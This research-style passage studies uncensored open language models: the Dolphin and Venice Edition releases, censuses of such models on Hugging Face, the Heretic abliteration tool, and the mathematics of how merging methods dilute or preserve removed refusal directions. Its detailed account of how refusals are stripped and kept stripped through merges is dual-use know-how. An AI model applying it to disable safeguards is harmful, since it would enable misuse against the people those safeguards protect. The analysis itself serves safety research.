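Later releases also deal with refusals differently. Hugging Face's *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano* page describes a model that "directly decensors" another company's assistant. Its makers used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to the card, it is the first model trained entirely in new environments for removing alignment. The scoring program can penalise refusals, which a filtered dataset only leaves unrewarded. Because "Dolphin" no longer refers to a single method, the name in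 a model's family tree doesn't show how the refusals were removed.

### The Venice Edition

The clearest commercial case is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 text, image, video and audio models, commissioned it from Dolphin's creator. Hugging Face's *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition* page, in a copy uploaded by another user, describes it as a collaboration to make "the most uncensored version of Mistral 24B". Venice made it the default model under the name Venice Uncensored.

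10a Labs reports that the makers combined fine-tuning with orthogonalization, the kind of weight edit used in abliteration. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025), a listing on a marketplace for model access, states that they started from Mistral's finished Instruct model, while the model tree on the re-uploaded copy lists the pretrained Mistral Small as the base. Both can be correct, since the Instruct model was built from the pretrained one, but a reader who saw only the pretrained model listed would wrongly assume that there had been few refusals to remove.

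The Venice Edition's card presents the model to businesses as an alternative to closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose owners can change or withdraw a version, see customers' queries and impose the same alignment on everyone. Businesses that use Dolphin set the alignment themselves through the system prompt ("You decide the alignment"). The card includes no advice to add an alignment layer, and it makes the user responsible for the output. Because a system prompt isn't part of the weights, models descended from the Venice Edition don't inherit any limits a business sets there.

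The best-known figure for the model is a refusal rate of 2.2%, which OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* contrasts with 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. The announcement is promotional and doesn't identify the test prompts. The system prompt could also make a large difference, since the model card includes one that the makers used to minimize refusals and warns that the model may behave in an unwanted way without it.

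Featherless AI's *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition-heretic-2* (2025), a model host's page, reports that the Venice Edition refused 10 of 100 prompts. The page describes a descendant whose maker ran Heretic, an automated abliteration tool, on the Venice Edition, which was already sold as uncensored, and reduced the refusals to 6 in 100. The 10% figure doesn't refute the 2.2% figure because the test conditions differ, and in both tests the Venice Edition answered at least nine out of ten prompts.

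The Venice Edition spread quickly through the Hub, where 10a Labs counted 73 redistributions by community members, compared with an average of 2.4 for an uncensored model. These are quantized copies of the same model in various formats, so they show how widely people copied it rather than how often they built on it. The Heretic version and Venice Role Play Uncensored are new models. The Venice Edition's makers built the latter "on top of our 24B Venice Edition", according to Hugging Face's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF* page. They gave the parent two more stages of pretraining and a light fine-tuning for role-play and adventure stories.

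These two descendants name their parent, but the origin of some other files is less clear. A model called "witherclone20merged" comes with a second copy of the Hugging Face page for *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition*. The publisher may have only renamed the Venice Edition, or may have modified it first, and the copied text doesn't show which. Readers who open the page will see the name Dolphin, but those who see only the model's name in a list won't.

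### Many applications, few recorded descendants

Dolphin is popular with software developers. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that run on an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. These range from ordinary chatbots and document tools to hacking software, and 499 of them (30%) use a Dolphin model. One GitHub user built both a hacking assistant and a malware generator on Dolphin. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the applications and nobody checked its classifications against human judgements.

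10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models on a user's own computer. Dolphin is in Ollama's standard catalogue, so a developer can add it to an application with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. Other uncensored models may be just as suitable but less convenient.

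Dolphin is less dominant among commercial websites. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that used uncensored models. MythoMax, a role-play model, appeared in 18 of them, while the most common Dolphin version appeared in six. One application had renamed its Dolphin models. Most of the applications offered erotic role-play, so their owners may well have preferred a model made for that purpose.

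All of these figures measure how much a model is used, not how many later models were built from it. An application sends text to a model and displays the reply, which doesn't change the weights or create a new model, so many applications could run the same Dolphin file without producing any descendants. A model that hardly anyone runs could still be one parent of a very popular merge.

Hartford's early WizardLM-7B-Uncensored has many more recorded uses than recorded descendants. Its Hugging Face page lists 85 Spaces (small web applications hosted on the site) that use it, while its model tree shows one fine-tune, one merge and four quantized copies. There may be other descendants whose publishers left the base-model field empty.

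## How often uncensored models become parents

Three different percentages could support the premise that people often use uncensored models as parents, and it is easy to quote one as if it were another:

- the merge share, which is the share of known uncensored models that are merges
- the parent share, which is the share of uncensored models that have at least one child
- the ancestry share, which is the share of all merges and fine-tunes that have an uncensored ancestor

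The merge share, parent share and ancestry share can differ widely. Suppose a hub holds 1,000 merges and fine-tunes, of which 100 are uncensored, and 20 of those 100 are merges. Only five of the 100 have children, but one of the five is very popular, and together they have 300 descendants. The merge share is then 20%, the parent share 5% and the ancestry share 30%. Someone who looked only at the parent share would think that building on uncensored models was rare, although 30% of the models on this hub descend from one.

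Researchers have measured the merge share twice, but their censuses don't report the parent share or the ancestry share, which bear more directly on the premise.

### Three censuses

Lin and colleagues searched the Hub for 15 terms associated with uncensored models, such as "uncensored" and "NSFW", and for the names of 41 well-known models. They added models from an online directory and from applications that advertise uncensored chat. By 1 July 2025 they had 17,104 candidates. A classifier labelled 11,598 of these as uncensored, based on their descriptions and recorded relatives. Two people then read the models' pages to find out how the publishers had made them, and could determine the method for 11,368. They counted 1,620 models made by training or fine-tuning, 548 by abliteration, 744 by merging and 8,647 by compression, nearly all of these quantized copies. Some models are in more than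 one category.

10a Labs searched with 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and added everything published by 15 prolific accounts, which gave 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 put each candidate into a single category and rejected 30% as false matches. The remaining 12,360 repositories, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, consist of 3,471 originals (models that the publishers uncensored themselves), 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

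In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched the Hub with 18 terms and kept only models that generate text. He found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts up to 9 September 2025, about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the Hub at the time. People had downloaded them 43.1 million times, not much more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the journal version (2025), he tested 20 of the models on unsafe prompts. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. He picked these 20 partly for their size and recency, so the result doesn't show that all 8,608 behave this way.

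All three censuses count repositories, and the same weights can appear in many repositories.

### How many uncensored models are merges

The merge share depends heavily on whether the total includes quantized copies:

| Census | Merges | Share with quantized copies | Share without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, to July 2025 | 744 | 6% of 11,598 | 26% of about 2,900 |
| 10a Labs, January 2024 to March 2026 | 547 | 4% of 12,182 | 14% of 4,018 |

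The figures without copies are more useful for questions of ancestry, because a quantized copy is only the same model in a smaller file.

The two censuses still differ by 12 points, probably for several reasons. One is that abliteration became much easier in November 2025, after Lin and colleagues had finished collecting data, and a surge of new originals lowered the share of merges in the later census. 10a Labs counted about 89 originals a month over the 22 months before the surge, or roughly 1,960 in total. Even if all 547 merges date from those months, the merge share at that point would have been 547 out of about 2,500, or 22%. The surge therefore explains at most 8 of the 12 points.

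Another reason may be a change in the starting models. 10a Labs found that merges most often involve Llama and Mistral models. But the share of new uncensored repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen family, and has stayed near half since. Sokhansanj saw the same shift, with Llama models falling from 66% of his repositories before March 2025 to 45% afterwards. Parents of a merge normally need the same shape, so hobbyists' existing Llama fine-tunes are of little use to someone who wants to merge a Qwen model.

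The rest may come from how the two teams sorted models. GPT-5 had to choose one category for each repository, so a merge that its publisher also abliterated could have ended up among the originals. Lin and colleagues let categories overlap. Their search terms also included "lewd" and "NSFW", which would bring in many role-play models, and several of the merges they describe are role-play models.

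Lin and colleagues describe their 744 merges as combining one or more uncensored models with others, which is the most direct evidence that uncensored models become parents. A merge share alone wouldn't show this, because a publisher can merge two ordinary models and remove the refusals afterwards. Among the examples, llama-2-16b-nastychat combines Meta's ordinary Llama 2 assistant with MLewd, an erotic role-play model. Cognitron-8B has two uncensored parents and a third chosen for its reasoning. The maker of SwallowMaid-8B merged six models, two of them uncensored, in three stages to get a model for role-play and storytelling. These merge-makers apparently chose uncensored parents because they don't refuse. Someone who picked an uncensored parent only for its writing style would have less reason to mention refusals on the model card, so a census would be less likely to include them.

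People also fine-tune uncensored models. ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B came from training an uncensored model on a toxic dataset. It is one of the 1,620 models in the training category, some of which have ordinary parents. Merges are therefore only some of the models with an uncensored parent.

### A few popular parents and a few large copiers

10a Labs gives an average of 2.4 copies per original, which is 8,164 copies divided by 3,471 originals. Some of the copies are presumably of merges, and counting merges among the models available to copy lowers the average to 2.0.

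The number of copies per original varies widely around either average. The account huihui-ai, which mostly modifies Chinese models, published 192 of the originals, or 5.5%. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of these, about 22% of all copies. That is about nine copies per huihui-ai model, compared with 1.9 per original from anyone else. Individual models vary even more, from four recorded copies for WizardLM-7B-Uncensored to 73 for the Venice Edition.

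At least 1,055 accounts published an original. Of these, 61% published only one, and the 22 most productive made 31% of all originals. Copying is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and one of them, mradermacher, made 36%.

One way to express this concentration is the effective number, which Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, applies to the parents of models that process images. If sᵢ is the share of account i, the effective number is

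N = 1 / Σ sᵢ².

If ten accounts have a tenth each, the sum of squared shares is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and N is 10. If one account has nearly everything, N is close to 1. For the copiers of uncensored models, the five largest shares (36%, 11%, 4%, 3% and 2%) bring the sum to 0.143, and the hundreds of small accounts can add at most 0.007. N is therefore about 7, so copying is as concentrated as if seven accounts did equal amounts of it, although at least 1,011 accounts make copies.

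Sokhansanj found similar concentration in his data. The top 20 accounts received 86% of all recorded downloads and the top five 61%. (His abstract gives about the same figure for the top 5% of accounts, which would be 65 accounts, so one of the two is probably a slip.)

This concentration makes copies a poor measure of how often people choose a model to build on. The third-largest copier, RichardErkhov, has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and 10a Labs considers the 364 uncensored ones incidental. Triangle104 selected models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". Mradermacher runs a partly automated service and takes requests from the public, with about 3,000 discussions so far, so its copies are better evidence of what people want. But a person who asks for a quantized copy probably wants to run the model rather than build on it. Laufer and colleagues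 found that quantized copies rarely have children.

If copies don't count as children, the merge figures give a rough upper limit on the share of originals that become parents. If every merge in the 10a Labs census had two uncensored parents, as Cognitron-8B does, and no two merges shared a parent, then 1,094 of the 3,471 originals, or 32%, would be parents of a merge. The true figure for these merges is probably far lower, because many will have only one uncensored parent and merge-makers tend to reuse the same popular models. Merges that the searches missed would raise the share of parents, and so would fine-tunes of uncensored models, which 10a Labs counts among the originals without separating them.

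### Heretic and the growth in supply

The supply of possible parents began to grow much faster in November 2025. Until then, abliterating a model required knowing how its internals worked. Heretic, the automated tool that someone later ran on the Venice Edition, needs only one command. According to 10a Labs, publishers uploaded about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The first 132 Heretic models appeared in November and made up 55.5% of that month's originals.

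The number of accounts that had ever published an original rose from about 640 to more than 1,055 in the same period. About 49% of Heretic users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods. One account, MuXodious, used Heretic on models from 72 different families in 79 days.

Heretic doesn't account for the whole increase. If it produced about 54% of the 338 monthly originals, the share 10a Labs gives for early 2026, that is roughly 183 a month, and the other 155 are still well above the earlier 89. Some of those 155 may also be Heretic models, since 21% of all originals have no indication of the method used. The earlier figure may also be too low, because 10a Labs dated models by upload but could count only those still online when it searched, and older models have had more time to disappear.

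Lin and colleagues counted 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including copies. 10a Labs reports 879 to 1,077 uploads a month in early 2026. The two counts use different definitions, but comparing them suggests that most of the recent growth is in originals rather than in total uploads.

*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story published by WXXI News in May 2026, reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The figure probably includes quantized copies, because 10a Labs had found only 3,471 original uncensored models of every kind two months earlier. The story also cites research by NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those uncensored by other methods. In mid-2025, Lin and colleagues had counted three times as many uncensored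 models made by training or fine-tuning as abliterated ones. If people choose parents from newly available models, more of the uncensored ancestors of future models will be abliterated assistants, which retain most of their developer's post-training.

A larger supply of uncensored models doesn't mean that people build on them more often. Models made with Heretic have had only months to become parents. Each new one increases the denominator of both the merge share and the parent share, so both shares can fall while the number of merges with uncensored parents rises. The ancestry share is less sensitive to this because its denominator is all merges and fine-tunes on the Hub, most of which don't involve removing refusals.

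### What the searches miss and what they wrongly include

All three counts depend mainly on what publishers write about their models. Lin and colleagues found 92% of their 17,104 candidates by searching for terms such as "uncensored". A merge of an uncensored model with two others will normally be missing from all three counts if its publisher gives it a new name and writes nothing about refusals.

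This probably distorts the merge share as well as the totals. Abliterated models are usually identified as such in their names, and quantized copies tend to keep the original's name, but merges usually get new names, so they are the easiest kind to miss. Nobody knows how many merges are undeclared, but if there were one for every declared merge, the merge share excluding copies would be 41% instead of 26% for Lin and colleagues, and 24% instead of 14% for 10a Labs.

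Neither study establishes how many uncensored models it missed. Lin and colleagues ran a sample of 84 models that they had labelled uncensored and confirmed every label, which shows that their classifier rarely includes a model wrongly. The classifier also recognised 99% of the uncensored models in its test data. But those models came from a directory of uncensored models or carried an "uncensored" tag, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method finds models that aren't openly described as uncensored. 10a Labs did no such checks and didn't estimate how many models its searches missed.

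Keyword searches can also pick up models that aren't uncensored. Sokhansanj searched for "roleplay", but a role-play model may still refuse requests. He also searched for "freed", in account names as well as model names. FreedomIntelligence is one of the accounts with the most models in his data, and at least some of its models may have been included only because the account's name contains "freed".

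The definition of "uncensored" has a larger effect. Lin and colleagues apply the word to any model without proper content filtering and ethical safeguards, including models that never had them. Their most downloaded uncensored model, with 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, the pretrained model from which NeuralPipe descends. Seven of their ten most downloaded models are original releases by Mistral AI or the research group EleutherAI. These seven account for about 40% of the roughly 179 million downloads in the census, which partly explains why Sokhansanj found only 43 million.

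This choice makes sense for a study of cybercrime, because a criminal doesn't care why a model answers, but it would be misleading for a study of ancestry. If Mistral-7B-v0.1 counts as uncensored, then every Mistral-7B fine-tune and merge has an uncensored ancestor, including those that a company later trained carefully to refuse. Some of the 744 merges may also count only because one parent was an original release like Mistral-7B-v0.1.

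The broad definition also affects the history. Lin and colleagues date the first 36 uncensored models, including EleutherAI's GPT-J, to 2 March 2022. But Laufer and colleagues explain that Hugging Face only started recording creation dates on that day and gave every older model the same date, so the 36 are the models that were already on the site.

### Whether family-tree data could supply the ancestry share

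Calculating the ancestry share requires a list of uncensored models and a record of which models descend from which, and both exist. Sokhansanj has published his data, and Lin and colleagues have promised to release their list. Laufer and colleagues have published the dataset, now called ModelBiome, behind their family trees. It records fine-tunes, merges, adapters and quantized copies as separate kinds of link. A snapshot from July 2025, the month in which Lin and colleagues finished collecting, contains 3.02 million parent-child links.

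The calculation itself is simple. Let U be the set of uncensored models, D the set of all merges and fine-tunes of text models, and A(x) the recorded ancestors of a model x. Then

ancestry share = (number of models x in D for which A(x) contains a member of U) / (number of models in D).

A program would follow the parent links from each merge or fine-tune as far back as they go and check whether any ancestor is uncensored. A merge with several uncensored ancestors counts only once.

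Cebrian did a similar calculation for another trait, using only direct links between parents and children. He asked how often models that process both images and text come from text-only ones. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tuning links from a text-generating parent, 50 (0.2%) led to a model that handles images. Those 50 are 4.7% of the 1,063 fine-tuning links that led to such models from any kind of parent. The second percentage is more than 20 times the first because it divides the same 50 links by a much smaller total. The parent share and the ancestry share could differ just as much.

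Merging makes a large gap more likely for uncensored models. Suppose that 5% of the models people choose as parents are uncensored or have an uncensored ancestor, and that merge-makers choose without regard to this. A merge of n models then has an uncensored ancestor with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 10% for two parents and 26% for six, as in SwallowMaid. If people then merge these merges, the share with an uncensored ancestor rises again in each generation. This share includes every merge with such an ancestor, however little the ancestor contributed to the weights.

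Dividing the 744 merges by the 11,594 merge links with a text-generating parent in Cebrian's analysis would not give a valid proportion, because a merge normally has a separate link to each of its parents and many merges have no recorded parents.

Missing links are the main weakness of the approach. About 60% of the image-processing models in Cebrian's data have no recorded parent, though some of these are new models that never had one. The losses compound over generations. If publishers record 70% of links, independently of one another, a program will find the connection to a grandparent in 49% of cases and to a great-grandparent in 34%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a publisher who doesn't want to mention an uncensored parent will leave out the link to it.

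The share of models with an uncensored ancestor, as calculated from ModelBiome, would therefore be a minimum, provided the list of uncensored models excludes original releases such as Mistral-7B-v0.1. The snapshot also predates Heretic, so it would miss the period when the number of possible uncensored parents grew fastest.

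## What merging does to removed refusals

A family tree can show that a merged model has an uncensored ancestor, but not whether the merged model still refuses harmful requests. Averaging an abliterated model with an ordinary one restores part of what abliteration removed, because the ordinary model still has it. How much comes back depends mainly on the merging method and each parent's share of the merge.

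### How the common methods work

Lin and colleagues found 14 merging methods among the 744 uncensored merges in their census. SLERP was the most common, followed by DARE-TIES, which combines two other methods. At least 538 of the merges were made with the program MergeKit.

The simplest method is linear averaging. For two parents with weights W₁ and W₂, the merge is

W = aW₁ + (1 − a)W₂,

where a is the share of W₁, between 0 and 1.

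SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, treats each parent's weights as an arrow and moves along the arc between the two tips instead of the straight line. If θ is the angle between the arrows and t is the share of W₂, then

W = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] W₁ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] W₂.

SLERP interpolates along an arc, which keeps the merged weights from shrinking as they do when vectors that point in different directions are averaged. But the weights of two fine-tunes of the same model point in almost the same direction. At an angle of two degrees, an equal SLERP merge multiplies each parent's weights by 0.50008 instead of 0.5, so what holds for averaging very nearly holds for SLERP too.

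Task arithmetic adds each parent's task vector, multiplied by a factor λ, to a common base model. With two parents and both λ set to 0.5, the result is an equal average of the parents. The factors don't have to add up to 1, though. If both are 1, the merged model gets each parent's changes at full strength.

TIES and DARE alter the task vectors before adding them. TIES is designed to keep the parents' changes from cancelling each other out. It discards the smallest changes in each task vector, then adds up the remaining changes to each weight and averages only those with the same sign as the total. If the remaining changes to a weight are +0.04, +0.01 and −0.03, the total is +0.02, so TIES drops the negative change and averages the other two to get +0.025.

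DARE deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest to keep the overall effect about the same. If it deletes 90% of them, it multiplies the remaining ones by ten. DARE-TIES also deletes changes at random, then resolves sign conflicts as TIES does.

### Averaging an abliterated model with an intact one

Let W₁ be a matrix from an abliterated model and W₂ the same matrix from a parent with its refusals intact. Abliteration has made rᵀW₁ zero, where r is the refusal direction, so a linear merge gives

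rᵀW = a rᵀW₁ + (1 − a) rᵀW₂ = (1 − a) rᵀW₂.

The merged model writes to the refusal direction again, at 1 − a times the intact parent's strength. In the earlier toy example, rᵀW was (2, 3) for the intact matrix and (0, 0) for the edited one, so an equal merge gives (1, 1.5).

The same calculation works over several generations. If hᵢ is the fraction of the component that parent i has and aᵢ is its share, the merge has

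h = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …

An equal merge of an abliterated and an intact model has h = ½. Merging this child equally with another intact model gives a grandchild with h = ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. An equal merge with another abliterated model instead gives h = ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼. Each further equal merge with an intact model halves the gap between h and 1, so the next generation after ¾ has h = ⅞.

The missing part therefore shrinks with each generation, like a distant ancestor's share of a descendant's genes. A model with one abliterated great-grandparent should have recovered most of the component, unless other branches of its tree also lead back to abliterated models, which is quite possible when makers keep reusing the same popular parents. Merges with h = ⅞ and h = ¼ count equally toward the ancestry share, so a high share wouldn't show that many models lack refusals.

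This result depends on the parents having a common base and the same refusal direction. That assumption is reasonable if both are light fine-tunes of one assistant. It is less safe if two teams separately trained the same pretrained model to refuse, since their models may use different directions. Suppose the intact parent refuses along a direction s whose cosine similarity to r is 0.6. The abliterated parent can't write along r, but it can still write along the part of s perpendicular to r, which has length 0.8. The merge would then probably keep more than half of the intact parent's ability to write along s.

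The result also doesn't cover uncensored fine-tunes, because fine-tuning doesn't set any particular direction to zero. Averaging an uncensored fine-tune with the assistant it came from halves the task vector that overrode the refusals. Only a test can show whether half of that vector still overrides them.

### When the edit survives whole

Task arithmetic can carry an abliteration over without diluting it. Let B be an intact assistant, A its abliterated version and C another fine-tune of B. If the maker adds both task vectors at full strength, the merge is

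W = B + (A − B) + (C − B) = C − r rᵀB.

Multiplying by rᵀ gives rᵀW = rᵀC − rᵀB, so the only component left along r is the change made by fine-tuning C. If C was lightly fine-tuned on an unrelated subject, that change may be very small. The merged model can then hardly write to the refusal direction, even though only one of its two parents was abliterated.

*Llama 3 SPPO abliterated 8B*, a merge on the Hugging Face Hub, follows this recipe exactly. Its page lists Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct as the base and gives a weight of 1.0 to both the abliterated version of that model and SPPO-Iter3, a fine-tune from the group UCLA-AGI. The merge is useful only as an example, since it had nine downloads in the month before the page was saved.

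DARE also preserves the edit on average. If r has 4,096 entries of about the same size and DARE deletes 90% of the changes, the component left along r is typically about 5% of the original. It would be larger if a few entries of r were much bigger than the rest, because the result would then depend on whether DARE deleted those. TIES doesn't guarantee this, because it discards the small parts of the edit, and other parents can outvote the rest weight by weight.

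Much also depends on whether the abliterated model is an ingredient or the base. With A as the base and intact parents W₁ and W₂, task arithmetic gives

rᵀW = λ₁ rᵀW₁ + λ₂ rᵀW₂,

since rᵀA is zero. Each intact parent's task vector now includes the component that abliteration had removed from A. If the two λ add up to one, the merge writes to r as strongly as an average of its intact parents, and the abliteration is gone. One 70-billion-parameter merge lists an abliterated version of Nvidia's Nemotron as a base on its Hugging Face page, alongside several other Llama 3 models. Its maker used TIES and Model Stock, a method that moves an average of the parents part of the way back towards the base, so this simple formula doesn't determine the outcome. The word "abliterated" in the recipe doesn't determine it either.

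### SwallowMaid in three stages

A more popular model, the role-play merge SwallowMaid, combines dilution and full-strength edits in one recipe. *SwallowMaid 8B L3 SPPO abliterated*, by the Hugging Face user v000000, gives the weights for each of the three stages. The page showed 4,810 downloads in a month.

In the first stage, v000000 averaged four Llama 3 models into a role-play mix. The recipe gives them weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.15, which MergeKit by default rescales to add up to one. This makes the mix 48% Hathor Respawn, 8% a fantasy-writing model, 32% Lumimaid-OAS and 12% Swallow, a Japanese-language model. OAS stands for orthogonal activation steering, another name for removing a refusal direction. If the other three models still had their full refusal component, the mix would keep 68% of it.

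The second stage uses task arithmetic, with SPPO-Iter3 as the base and the role-play mix R added at a weight of 0.35. SPPO-Iter3 also appears in the list of ingredients at a weight of 1.0, but its task vector relative to itself is zero, so this has no effect. The result is

SPPO + 0.35 (R − SPPO) = 0.65 SPPO + 0.35 R.

This is an ordinary average, so Lumimaid-OAS now has a share of 0.35 × 0.32, or about 11%, and the model has about 89% of the refusal component. If v000000 had stopped here, SwallowMaid would have had an uncensored ancestor but might well have refused nearly as often as SPPO-Iter3.

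In the third stage, v000000 added an abliteration adapter at full weight. An adapter stores a change to a matrix as the product of two much thinner matrices. Abliteration suits this format well because its change, −r rᵀB, is already the product of a column, −r, and a row, rᵀB. A small file can therefore hold the whole edit, and anyone can add it to another model of the same family.

If the adapter holds the edit that would remove the whole refusal component from Meta's original assistant, it subtracts 100% of that component from a model that has only 89% of it left. SwallowMaid would end up at about −11%, writing weakly in the opposite direction. This rough estimate assumes that the edits in Lumimaid-OAS and the adapter use the same direction and that the other ingredients are intact. Adding a ready-made edit can subtract too much, whereas abliterating the finished model would bring the component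 to zero whatever its previous value.

Lin and colleagues counted six models in SwallowMaid, which correspond to five models and the adapter in the recipe. The card describes the result as "fully uncensored", which is almost entirely due to the adapter added in the last stage. The base-model field on Hugging Face's *SwallowMaid-8B-Llama-3-SPPO-abliterated* page lists the adapter and the intermediate merge from the second stage, but omits Lumimaid-OAS, which contributed little to the change in refusals.

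### Why half the component need not mean half the refusals

The fraction h describes the weights, but what matters to a user is how many requests the model refuses. A model's answer often turns on whether it opens with a refusal such as "I cannot". Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, use a refusal score based on this opening:

score = log(probability of a refusal word) − log(probability of any other word).

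A score of 0 means both are equally likely. A score of +4 corresponds to a 98% chance of a refusal word, and −4 to a 2% chance.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a merge with half of the refusal component scores halfway between its abliterated and intact parents. For a blatantly harmful request, the intact parent might score +8 and the abliterated one −2, so the merge scores +3 and refuses 95% of the time. For a more ambiguous request, the parents might score +2 and −6, so the merge scores −2 and refuses 12% of the time. The same merge therefore keeps nearly all refusals of the first request but loses most refusals of the second, and its overall response rate would depend on the mix of requests in the test.

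In a real model, the score probably won't be exactly halfway, because later layers' outputs depend on what earlier layers have written. A weaker early signal can lead later layers to write less along r too, or they may compensate for it.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues give some indirect evidence of how uneven the effect can be. They wanted to stop models from refusing harmless requests that merely look harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). They computed a "false refusal" direction from such requests and removed it from the activations. In Meta's Llama-2 7B chat model, this also removed many legitimate refusals. The model answered 46.1% of harmful prompts, up from 2.3%. Removing the ordinary refusal direction raised the share to 93.0%.

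The two directions evidently overlapped. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the overlap before removing the false refusal direction:

w′ = w − λ v vᵀw,

where w is the false refusal direction and v the ordinary one. At λ = 1, the subtraction takes away the whole overlap, and the model answered only 3.1% of the harmful prompts. In partial orthogonalization, λ is smaller, and removing w′ disturbs ordinary refusals more.

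All the models complied more as λ fell, but at different rates. Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B stayed relatively safe for values of λ near 1, then became much more likely to answer harmful prompts. Llama-2 13B still refused most harmful prompts even at low values, although it answered many more of the harmless ones. The response to a single request could also change gradually. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama-2 7B refused at λ = 1, agreed but added warnings at 0.8, and gave plain instructions at 0.6.

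These values of λ don't translate into values of h, because λ sets how much the deleted direction overlaps with the refusal direction, whereas a merge weakens the refusal direction itself by a known fraction. Two findings from the experiments do apply to merges. Models differ in how much interference their refusals can withstand, and they tend to stop refusing borderline requests first.

### Response rates of real merges

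Hammoud and colleagues addressed this question directly in a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper as showing that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result. The calculations above suggest that the size of this risk should vary a great deal from one merge to another.

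Lin and colleagues made the only measurements of uncensored merges taken from the Hub. They randomly sampled 12 merges from their census and tested the merges and their parent models on the same 55 harmful prompts as the other uncensored models. The average response rate was 65.82% for the merges and 62.46% for their parents. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the merges' replies at 4.03 out of 5 and that of the parents' replies at 3.83.

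On average, merging did not bring refusals back in this sample. But the parents already answered nearly two thirds of the prompts, so many of them must have been uncensored too, and merging had few refusals to restore. A better test would include only merges of one uncensored and one intact parent. The census also relied largely on publishers' descriptions, so it would probably have missed a merge that had an uncensored parent but refused normally.

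Lin and colleagues give separate figures for one merge, Konstanta-7B:

| Model | Response rate | Harmfulness, rated by GPT-4o | Harmfulness, rated by Llama-3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiVoT-0.1-Evil-a (parent) | 85.45% | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| NeuralOmniBeagle-7B-v2 (parent) | 47.27% | 3.83 | 3.84 |
| Konstanta-7B (merge) | 58.18% | 4.65 | 4.65 |

Konstanta answered 32 of the 55 prompts, which is closer to the milder parent's 26 than to the other parent's 47, but its harmfulness score is almost the same as that of the parent called Evil. The two measures are hard to reconcile. If the ratings cover all 55 replies, giving every answer the maximum of 5 and every refusal the minimum of 1 would produce an average of only 3.3. The test identifies refusals by stock phrases, so it probably counted some harmful answers with disclaimers as refusals. In that case, the response rate understates how much the merge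 inherited from its uncensored parent.

### A case where the refusing parent wins

Choudhary and colleagues found a very different pattern in a controlled experiment. They started from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google assistant that refused 28.7% of harmful prompts disguised to get past safety training. They fine-tuned one copy on about 262,000 examples to refuse such prompts, and another on about 9,000 examples to rate the harmfulness of medical requests from 0 to 3. Then they merged the two copies with equal weight, using each of four methods.

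Because the refusing copy had far more training data, Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version trained on only 9,000 examples. The table shows the share of attacks that each model refused.

| Model | Original experiment | With matched amounts of data |
|---|---|---|
| Parent trained to refuse | 88.0% | 77.0% |
| Parent trained to grade | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Linear merge | 81.1% | 58.8% |
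| SLERP merge | 81.2% | 58.8% |
| TIES merge | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 85.3% | 29.2% |

If refusals had followed the parents' shares, the merges would have refused about 44% of attacks in the original experiment and 39% with matched data. Seven of the eight refused far more. However, the merges mostly lost the grading skill. The grading parent assigned the right grade to 77.0% of requests, and no merge exceeded 20.0%. SLERP behaved almost exactly like linear averaging because the angles were so small that MergeKit treated the weights as parallel.

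Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the task vectors. In every layer, the refusing parent's task vector was four to five times as large as the grading parent's. TIES favours large changes, and where the parents' changes had opposite signs, it kept the refusing parent's sign 73.5% of the time. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so the parents' changes didn't cancel each other out.

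The matched experiment partly supports this account. Training the refusing parent on less data made far fewer large changes to its weights, and all four merges refused less. The DARE-TIES result reversed, with that merge recovering more of the grading skill than any other and losing most of the refusals. But grading accuracy stayed very low with the other three methods. The new refusing parent also refused less before merging, so, as Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't separate the effect of a task vector's size from that of the behaviour's strength. They suggest scaling both task vectors to the same size before merging, which would be a cleaner test.

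These results don't show that an intact parent usually restores the refusals of an abliterated one. The parent that refused 0.8% of attacks was a harm classifier that had learned to respond to requests with a grade, which doesn't count as a refusal. Nobody had removed the refusal mechanism it inherited from Gemma, and much of it may have remained. If so, the merged model could refuse once the merge had disrupted the habit of grading. In an abliterated parent, the edited matrices can't write to the refusal direction at all, so the merge gets only the other parent's contribution to that direction.

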